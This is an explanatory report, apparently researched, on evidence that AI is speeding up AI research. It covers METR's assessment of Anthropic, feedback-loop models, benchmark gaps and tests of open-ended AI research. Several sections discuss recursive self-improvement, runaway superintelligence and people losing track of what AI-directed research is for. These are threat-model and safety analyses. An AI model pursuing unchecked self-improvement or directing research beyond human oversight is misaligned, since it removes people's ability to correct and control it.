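Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers had got most of what they could from existing data and should run experiments instead. To measure the compute bottleneck, a company could randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group improved its algorithms. Other experiments could test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones, and how much apparent software progress comes from better data. They didn't expect these experiments to resolve the whole dispute. A test at frontier scale needs as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations have, and researchers could still interpret the results with a bad model.

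No company appears to have published an experiment in which teams received random amounts of both labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues were still asking for one in September 2026, and they noted that it would be expensive. They suggest saving money by using AI labour in place of human labour. Companies could also run a cheaper survey, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The survey would put the right question to people who make such decisions, but it would measure their beliefs rather than actual progress.

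A simpler trial would compare the same researchers with and without AI help. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* described this as hard to organise, and it hadn't been done either when the article was published. The trial would measure how much AI helps researchers, but not how much that help depends on chips.

Researchers have made some progress on the other proposals. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of small and large scales bears on whether methods transfer between them. METR has also measured how AI agents' progress changes with spending on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements at low cost at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for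 each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents' budget covered both their own running costs and the chips for their experiments, so they probably ran short of good ideas before they ran short of compute. The evidence is thin because the agents' results come from a single run and the human costs from interviews.

### Where compute enters the feedback loop

The effect of compute depends on how the rest of the research process works, though most of these arguments treat it as a separate obstacle. In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues model that process by adding one part at a time. Their simplest model has only researchers and algorithms. The next includes AI capabilities, which close the feedback loop. A further version adds data, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration stays the same, but scarce chips can weaken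 the link from more capable AI to better algorithms, so the loop may be strong enough to accelerate at first and later become too weak.

In other versions, acceleration might be partial or brief. AI might improve rapidly at optimising algorithms without becoming much more useful to the wider economy. It might also improve only some of the algorithms that training needs. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt.

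The last main model allows the number of chips to grow. More capable AI earns money, the money buys chips and data, and these make AI more capable. Progress could then accelerate even if the software loop alone weren't enough to accelerate it. Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger loop to be slower, and local opposition can constrain it as well as money. They report that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

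For their calculation, they rearrange the condition for self-sustaining acceleration into a product:

return to research × (capability → research effort) × (algorithms → capability) > 1

The return to research is essentially r, but research effort now includes compute as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year. They estimate the last factor at 6.5 from the relation between training compute and Epoch's Capabilities Index. Tripling algorithmic efficiency therefore raises a model's score on the index by about seven points. For the pace to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort, which gives the threshold of 15 percent per point, with continuous compounding.

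The estimate of how much AI contributes is much rougher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than that model. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. The paper spreads that fourfold gain over the 16 points to get a productivity gain of 9 percent per point, and uses this figure to conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough".

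The conclusion depends on the estimates used. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting improvements at every stage of development. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls to about 7 percent a point, and 9 percent would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies to people's work, which is only part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one third and compute doesn't increase, making people four times as productive raises research effort by only about 60 percent, or 3 percent a point. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger, which is the bottom of Naam's range.

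Cunningham and Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in their note for METR and describe it as a first draft they hope to improve. They don't appear to have revised it since November. That month, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found no sign that compute or anything else would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

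## What measurements of AI-assisted AI research show

METR reached its tentative view of the bottlenecks after an unusually close study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November.

METR could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and figures for how much code people merged. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic held back a few pieces of information. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies let it use their models.

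Its main conclusion is an estimate of the acceleration factor, which is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in an earlier period. METR thinks that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

### A steeper line

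The best public evidence for the doubling is a graph of Anthropic's models' scores on the company's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer summary, that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. The confidence interval covers uncertainty about the slope of the line, while the wider range of 1.3 to 3 is METR's overall judgement.

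dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, puts the recent slope at 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15. If Epoch's rule of thumb (five points for each doubling of the time horizon) also holds for Anthropic's index, the length of task that its models can complete used to double about every four months and now doubles about every two.

Three unreleased models help to establish the new slope. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks these models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept its old pace. He points out that the public models alone would leave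 that possibility open.

The jump may still exaggerate the change in slope. Suppose an index used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 21, but also makes a single jump of 8 points this year. It gains 29 points in total, so its rate appears to have nearly doubled. Toby Ord makes this objection, according to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off gain. Allowing for that, Ord estimates that the slope rose by a factor of about 1.4. dprkay also fits a jump followed by a new slope, and finds that a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well.

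METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version gave a factor of around two. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives Ord a different reply: the graph isn't METR's main reason for believing in the doubling, just the part that Anthropic didn't redact. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But critics can't examine that stronger evidence, so they can only argue with the weaker part of the case.

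### Whether AI caused it

Anthropic's training runs were growing both before and after October 2025, so compute could explain the steeper line only if it had started growing faster. METR had Anthropic's training compute figures for many areas of its work and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Rodriguez says other causes, such as a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a big research breakthrough, may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. The timing is consistent with this, since the line steepens at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers also told METR that AI had sped up their areas a lot, and one described finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked.

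Even if the 80 percent is right, AI makes Anthropic's progress only about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, not twice as fast. AI would account for 0.72 of the rise from 1 to 1.9 and other causes for 0.18, so progress without AI would be 1.18 times as fast as before. The 1.6 is easy to confuse with the 1.9, which compares progress with an earlier year.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that dates from 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers an alternative explanation, that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning training as OpenAI, a year later. Companies train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. When OpenAI introduced them in mid-to-late 2024, Epoch's index for the best models from any company began to rise about twice as fast. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also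 suddenly doubled. The two changes look much the same, with a roughly straight line on either side. Nobody credited coding agents with the change at OpenAI, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough.

In nostalgebraist's account, one change in training method gave OpenAI a steeper trend line that stayed steep, which weakens the argument that causes other than AI couldn't have lasted. METR's view partly allows for something similar, because it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. But if the total has stayed at about 1.9 while AI's share grew, the other causes must have faded at about the same rate, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence. It would be less of a coincidence if the total has been rising, and METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently increased again.

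METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's rate of progress before October 2025 was unusually low, which makes a doubling less impressive. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models. That may be because Anthropic was catching up, or because its rivals tuned their models more closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli was convinced of the result after he tried to check it with public data, though he had expected to cast doubt on it.

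### How much AI does alone

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by doing fully autonomous work. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role, and researchers reported early examples of it in several parts of the training process. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

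Anthropic's figures seem to show AI playing a larger part. By the company's own count, Claude did almost none of its research work end to end in early 2026 and about a quarter of it by August, with people supervising. Both accounts can be true if that quarter is mostly ordinary work. A model could run thousands of routine experiments from start to finish without making any of the most important discoveries, and a count of tasks would not distinguish between the two kinds of work.

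### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and let METR disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure and, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks.

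The public can read METR's conclusions about bottlenecks but can't check them. METR looked for limits on data, algorithmic progress, training compute and compute for experiments. It changed its view several times as it received more detailed information, so it isn't confident in the result.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is reasonable, but a company would have the same reason to keep the details secret if they were unconvincing. METR says the public must rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. It also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that members of its own team disagreed.

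### Anthropic's own account

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that its conclusion about automated research lacked adequate support. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of a model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

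Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered February to July. A blog commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but was less confident in that rating because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet doubling its pace.

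Rodriguez quotes the August report as saying that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, but readers of the public report would hardly have guessed that it was so close to 2. METR compared the public version with a private one and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

Later estimates were higher. Mowshowitz says that in September Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He also cites a figure of about 1.7 from the system card for a smaller model, Haiku. The increase to 1.9 in METR's assessment came from adding more unreleased models.

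The number 2 matters because Anthropic has attached a safety commitment to it. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions in its Responsible Scaling Policy:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research.
2. AI's automation of that research is a plausible cause, rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

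By the time it meets both, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its own AI development.

Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its registration statement on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Cotra reported on 6 November that Anthropic had written in the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold. Rodriguez says that Anthropic states this too in a later version of the filing, citing both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic had not said what it would do as a result, only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish has promised a report that will give the company's own analysis and explain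 where it stands on the policy.

Anthropic has a reason to understate its figures, because declaring the threshold met creates obligations, and a reason to overstate them, because investors may like to hear that AI is building better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without such improvement. Anthropic's figures and METR's come from much the same internal data, so their agreement on a number near 2 is not independent confirmation.

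### Four quantities that people confuse

People have described AI's effect on Anthropic as eightfold, twelvefold and twofold, and these numbers don't contradict each other, because they measure different things:

| What grew | Factor | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day | 8 | Anthropic in 2021–2024 |
| Productivity, as staff report it | about 12 | The same staff without AI |
| A researcher's output, estimated from the code | more than 2 | The same researcher without coding agents |
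| Growth of scores on Anthropic's index | 1.9 | The rate before October 2025 |

The figure for code comes from Anthropic and covers the second quarter of 2026. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to work out what it implies about research. Coding is only part of the job, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. But under every model Kwa tried, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive.

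A simple version of the calculation applies the formula from the discussion of compute to two inputs, coding and all other work, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If coding has a weight of one third and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles a researcher's output. With a weight of one half, output rises to 2.8 times its original level. Kwa's result also depends on each line of code being as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI takes three lines to do what a person did in one, eight times as many lines do less than three times as much. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

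METR took the figure of 12 from interviews and informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat system, where staff estimated how much their most capable unreleased model helped them. It is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. People are bad at this kind of estimate. In a METR (2025) trial of early-2025 tools, software developers believed that AI was making them faster when it made their tasks take 19 percent longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, so we can't infer from the trial how much they help now, but it shows that users can be wrong about whether a tool helps at all.

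Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the increase in the pace of research could be modest. If labour has a weight of one third and compute stays fixed, as in the earlier calculation, a factor of 12 would multiply research effort by only about 2.3. Some of the extra output may also be work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, such as extra versions of a chart.

Capability growth also differs from research speed because some of it comes from training with more compute. If compute accounts for half of AI progress, as it recently has across the industry, and that half has kept its old pace, then the half that comes from better software must have become about 2.8 times as fast to bring the total to 1.9 times its old pace. The index could therefore understate how much AI has sped up the research itself. It could also overstate the speedup if the models have improved most at passing tests.

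None of these four quantities measures whether anyone understood the work. An eightfold increase in merged code, for example, doesn't show how much of that code people read.

### Benchmarks and real work

METR's time horizons are the best-known way to put test results on a scale people can picture. The blog post *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from ones that take a person a second to ones on which experts can make progress for eight hours, and measured difficulty by the time people needed. A model's 50 percent horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The 80 percent horizon is much shorter because the model must succeed 80 percent of the time.

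METR at first found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, slightly more than tripling each year. After METR updated its tasks in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizeable share of their compute for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used for reasoning models. nostalgebraist gives a similar explanation for the steeper line at Anthropic but makes a different forecast.

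Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a November 2026 follow-up to his argument that the feedback loop is weak, compares these horizons with records of actual work. In September, OpenAI published its models' monthly success rates from January to July on internal tasks of various lengths. Google published a similar chart for a single period with Gemini Argon, and in November OpenAI published a longer series with a revised method.

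Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's own figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the AI's tools. Benchmarks would predict a horizon of roughly six to nine hours, which is 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

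Part of this gap arises because the two sources count different people's time. METR measured how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a full factor of ten would leave a threefold or fourfold gap. Naam also recognises that exponential growth closes gaps quickly. A factor of 100 is about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at one doubling every four months.

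His more important claim is therefore that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. If that continues, the gap will widen, and forecasts based on benchmarks will be wrong about the speed of progress as well as its level.

One problem with using work records in this way is that the tasks change from month to month. Researchers who find that a model can fix simple bugs will presumably start giving it difficult ones, and a difficult bug may take an expert the same 20 minutes as a simple one. The model's success rate could then stay flat while the model got much better. A benchmark avoids this by keeping its tasks fixed, but it leaves out tasks that a computer can't mark. Reliability also matters less when failures are quick to spot. If a researcher can see within a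 minute that an attempt has failed, it may be worth handing over a two-hour job that AI completes only half the time.

METR shares Naam's worry about easily marked tasks and lists it as one reason its estimate of the acceleration may be too high. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress* gives the older example of language models that, by 2018, were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most purposes. Benchmarks can also underestimate acceleration. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has recently begun to solve famous open problems.

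The two bodies of evidence come from different companies, so benchmark scores at Anthropic could be rising twice as fast as before while AI at OpenAI still fails at many half-hour jobs. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI's figures. His data are more relevant to an intelligence explosion because they come from work inside AI companies, but they measure completed tasks rather than how much faster the research went.

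### What the money bought

Another objection is that Anthropic has been spending more. Naam reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration in AI, though their analysis does not establish how much of the acceleration came from AI's help with research.

This doesn't directly contradict METR, whose confident statement was about *training* compute. A company can also spend more on experiments, staff and running AI agents. Spending on agents is hard to classify, because the company pays for the chips that run automated researchers, and AI contributes through those same chips. If Anthropic bought ten times as much agent time and its research sped up, both the extra spending and AI would explain the speed-up.

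Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, from $1.2 billion a year earlier. On 10 November it disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). These commitments are for future spending, with only $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and much of the rest extending through 2045. They can't have caused an acceleration that began in October 2025, but they will make any later acceleration harder to attribute to AI.

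### From a faster rate to a runaway

A line that rises 15 points a year and then 29 has steepened once. If AI's improvements were compounding, the line would keep getting steeper, perhaps rising 40 points a year and then 60. A year of scores from a handful of models is too little to show reliably whether this is happening, particularly when a single large training run may account for part of the rise.

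A weak feedback loop could also produce about a doubling. In Cunningham and colleagues' simplest model, a loop at half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration eventually doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, which then stays at that level. A loop above the threshold would also pass through a doubling before becoming much faster, so the acceleration factor alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

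Several forecasters have nevertheless changed their minds substantially. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He now says he was seriously wrong and calls METR's findings a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. The subtitle of Cotra's article says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds", an assumption the sceptics reject. Because Greenblatt had thought a doubling unlikely, his surprise is a good reason to take fast scenarios more seriously, though a weaker reason to expect the next doubling on schedule.

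METR looked only 12 months ahead for bottlenecks. Its findings also don't establish how long each cycle of AI improving AI takes, or whether each cycle takes much less time than the last, as Ord's condition for runaway growth requires. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models within about four months, but three dates are too few to show whether the interval between models is shrinking, and dprkay suspects that some of Anthropic's recent models are versions of one another.

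No one has yet measured what happens when only the software improves. Anthropic was also using more compute during its year of rapid progress, so the results can't show whether AI would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, as a software-only explosion requires. The evidence would be stronger if the acceleration factor rose again at a company whose spending on chips and people had stopped growing, but no leading company seems likely to choose to stop increasing its spending.

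## Whether AI systems can find problems nobody has posed

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and someone has to specify them. As long as people specify the tasks, they keep some control over where research goes, because they know what each piece of work was for even when they can't follow every result. If AI systems also chose the questions, people could lose track of the purpose of the research as well as its methods.

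This control can be loose. A manager who tells a thousand agents to find something interesting has technically set the question, but the agents then decide what she sees. Who "directs" AI research therefore depends on how much a person decides in advance.

### Four abilities

The work of a bus company can illustrate four abilities that people often run together:

1. Solving a set problem. Given the routes and the number of buses, find the timetable with the shortest waits.
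2. Choosing among known problems. Decide which of the forty complaints on file to deal with first.
3. Posing a new problem. Ask whether people would give up their cars if the buses ran all night, which nobody at the company had considered.
4. Noticing a fault or opportunity that nobody had seen. Spot that the journey times on one route look odd, because the clocks on half its buses run slow.

The abilities overlap, since someone who notices the slow clocks will probably go on to ask new questions about them. But while a computer can easily compare two timetables, no automatic test could show that night buses were worth asking about.

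Current AI systems perform best when such a test exists. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents at AI companies complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, in areas where progress is easy to verify. Even an AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis would be solving a problem that Riemann posed in 1859.

### Searching with a score

Some AI systems search through huge numbers of possibilities without anyone telling them what the answer should look like. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does this with computer programs. In outline:

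1. People supply a working program and a way to score any variation on it, for instance by how fast it runs.
2. A language model proposes changes to the program.
3. A computer runs each changed version and scores it.
4. AlphaEvolve keeps promising versions, and the language model proposes further changes to those.

AlphaEvolve's programs change from round to round, but the way they are scored does not. DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to find a better way to split up the large matrix multiplications used to train its Gemini models. According to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), this made that part of the work 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. DeepMind also claims that AlphaEvolve can handle large classes of problems without much expert supervision of each one. Even so, someone had to decide that the speed of matrix multiplication was worth improving.

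The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies a similar search to AI agents that write code. An agent modifies its own code, and the system scores the new version on two standard programming tests, SWE-bench and Polyglot. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that these scores determine which agents the system keeps, and that parts of the search process never change. The system stores the agents in a branching archive, so it can return to an older agent and try a different change. This is a form of recursive self-improvement, but because people chose the tests, even an agent with very strange code is still solving a problem that people set.

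Both systems can therefore find solutions nobody imagined, but neither decides what counts as a solution. A search with no fixed goal would need another way to tell an interesting result from a merely odd one.

### Novel and learnable to whom

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended if its output stays both novel and learnable to an observer. They define novelty and learnability by how well the observer can predict the output.

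Suppose someone has read the first ten papers a system produced and tries to guess what the later ones contain. The papers are novel if her guesses get worse the further ahead she looks, and learnable if reading more of them improves her guesses about the rest. If the system keeps rearranging the same idea, its papers aren't novel, because she soon knows what to expect. A stream of random digits isn't learnable, because reading more of it doesn't help her predict the next digit.

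Hughes and colleagues point out that whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer and on how much that observer can learn. The same series of papers could be open-ended to a powerful AI and baffling to a person. So a system that keeps getting more capable might stop being open-ended to people without any change in how it works. The same could happen if it produced papers faster than people could read them, because they wouldn't have time to learn from them.

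It also matters who judges. Hughes and colleagues suggest that people could rate novelty and learnability directly or have language models do it, and they see no reason in principle why a system couldn't judge its own output. If people are the judges, the output has to be something people can learn from to meet the definition, but a system that judged itself could meet it with output nobody else understands. The chess researchers who looked for new ideas in AlphaZero used another program as the judge first, and then grandmasters.

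A system could also meet the definition by producing an endless series of new, teachable theorems about one obscure kind of knot, without working on any problem that people care about.

### Two research questions and six days

The most careful test of AI on open-ended research is the trial that Salvaggio discusses, in which agents received research questions from unpublished papers, so they couldn't look up the findings. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation. They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model designed for tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

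The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 of model credits, time on rented chips and full access to the web. The authors gave the agents' two papers a 2 and a 1 on the conference's scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

Both sets of human authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents gave up on those ideas after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. In the project on personas, the agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it sought could exist. One of the human authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

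The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. Their reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. But it listed the fatal objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They failed at choosing among known problems, which looks easier than finding new ones. They also ignored length limits, and both finished with more than half of their credits unspent.

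Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's agent software. The model made most of the same mistakes, except that it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It did improve on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset in which the shift had happened naturally.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The graders had also spent months on their research and used far more computing power than the agents. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report that they had got nowhere. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent. They also surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, whose median estimate was a 30 percent chance of at least a weak acceptance.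 Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck on them, but the agents got past every error except one.

Newer models have since overtaken both, so the July result may already be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues planned further runs with Opus 5 and Fable 5, but Anthropic deliberately limits Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research. This makes it hard for outsiders to test the strongest models on this kind of work. Newer models have been more successful in other fields, though none of those successes involved grading a whole research project.

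### A different first move

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another, as with 6, 10 and 15. In 1966 the mathematician Paul Erdős and two colleagues gave each number *n* in such a set a weight of 1/(*n* log *n*), so that larger numbers count for less. The weights of 6, 10 and 15 add up to about 0.16. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a blog post by one of the mathematicians who studied the proof, states the conjecture that, roughly, if every number in a primitive set is large, the total can't be much more than 1, and any excess shrinks towards zero as the numbers get larger.

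Liam Price, an amateur, gave ChatGPT problem 1196 from a public list of Erdős's problems, and it found a proof in about 80 minutes. heise online's *Creative solution* reports that Price didn't know which problem he had solved and that Lean has checked the proof. His prompt, as a commenter reproduced it in pr337h4m's forum thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, gave the problem, told ChatGPT not to search the internet, and warned that the argument might need creative and novel elements, but it contained no mathematical advice.

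The method that mathematicians drew from the proof uses, in outline, a random walk that moves from each number to a larger multiple of it. The walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set, because no member of such a set divides another. The chances of visiting each member therefore can't add up to more than 1. With suitable steps, the chance of visiting a large number *n* is almost exactly 1/(*n* log *n*), and the conjecture follows.

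ChatGPT was given an existing math problem, but it found an approach that specialists had overlooked for decades. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Terence Tao says the specialists had all made "a slight wrong turn at move one", and that the problem may have been easier than people expected. Mathematicians have since used the method to prove another conjecture from 1966, so the method turned out to be more valuable than the original answer.

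This is hard to reconcile with the agents that couldn't escape their own dead ends. The difference may be partly that anyone can abandon a failed proof and start again, and failed attempts usually go unreported, whereas an agent on a six-day project has to build on its own earlier mistakes. Price only occasionally gives ChatGPT an Erdős problem to see what it produces, so one success doesn't establish how often this works.

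### The repeats beside a gene

The best candidate for an AI noticing something nobody had asked about comes from biology, but its originality is disputed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reported a finding that the company's agents made with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

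Automated searches of DNA databases usually sort genes by features people chose in advance. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains that these searches miss anything unusual outside those features unless an expert examines the data, and that there is far too much data for experts to examine. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could examine it instead.

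*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how researchers asked Claude to find interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, that nobody had characterised. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of the enzymes in 21 hours and picked out 20. One agent, reading raw DNA, noticed evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for one enzyme. It counted them, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but apparently not of the significance of the repeats and a neighbouring gene. Anthropic's scientists then did the laboratory work, but nobody knows yet what the system does.

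By Anthropic's account, people chose the family of enzymes, and the agents chose which leads to pursue and noticed the repeats. Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. He had also shared unpublished drafts about them with Claude while using it for his work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to those transcripts.

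Mestre accepts that he can't prove Anthropic took his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says it's more plausible that the search involved more human direction and prior knowledge than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin adds that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London is more impressed, because Claude had to judge for itself what was interesting. But he thinks most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

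Mestre has a good case that his team found the systems first. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times (republished in The Irish Times) that many people in the field knew about them, and a 2023 patent filing covers the enzymes Mestre found. These facts are much weaker evidence that Claude didn't notice the repeats by itself, since two groups often find the same thing independently. Amodei said a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

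Anthropic could settle much of this by giving the same instructions to a model trained before Mestre shared his work, and by publishing the exact prompts. If that model found the repeats, his drafts couldn't be the explanation. The prompts would help show how much the biologists steered the search. Until Anthropic does something like this, the case is decent evidence that AI can notice an anomaly in data people have told it to examine, but poor evidence that it can do so without expert guidance.

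### Where discovery has sped up

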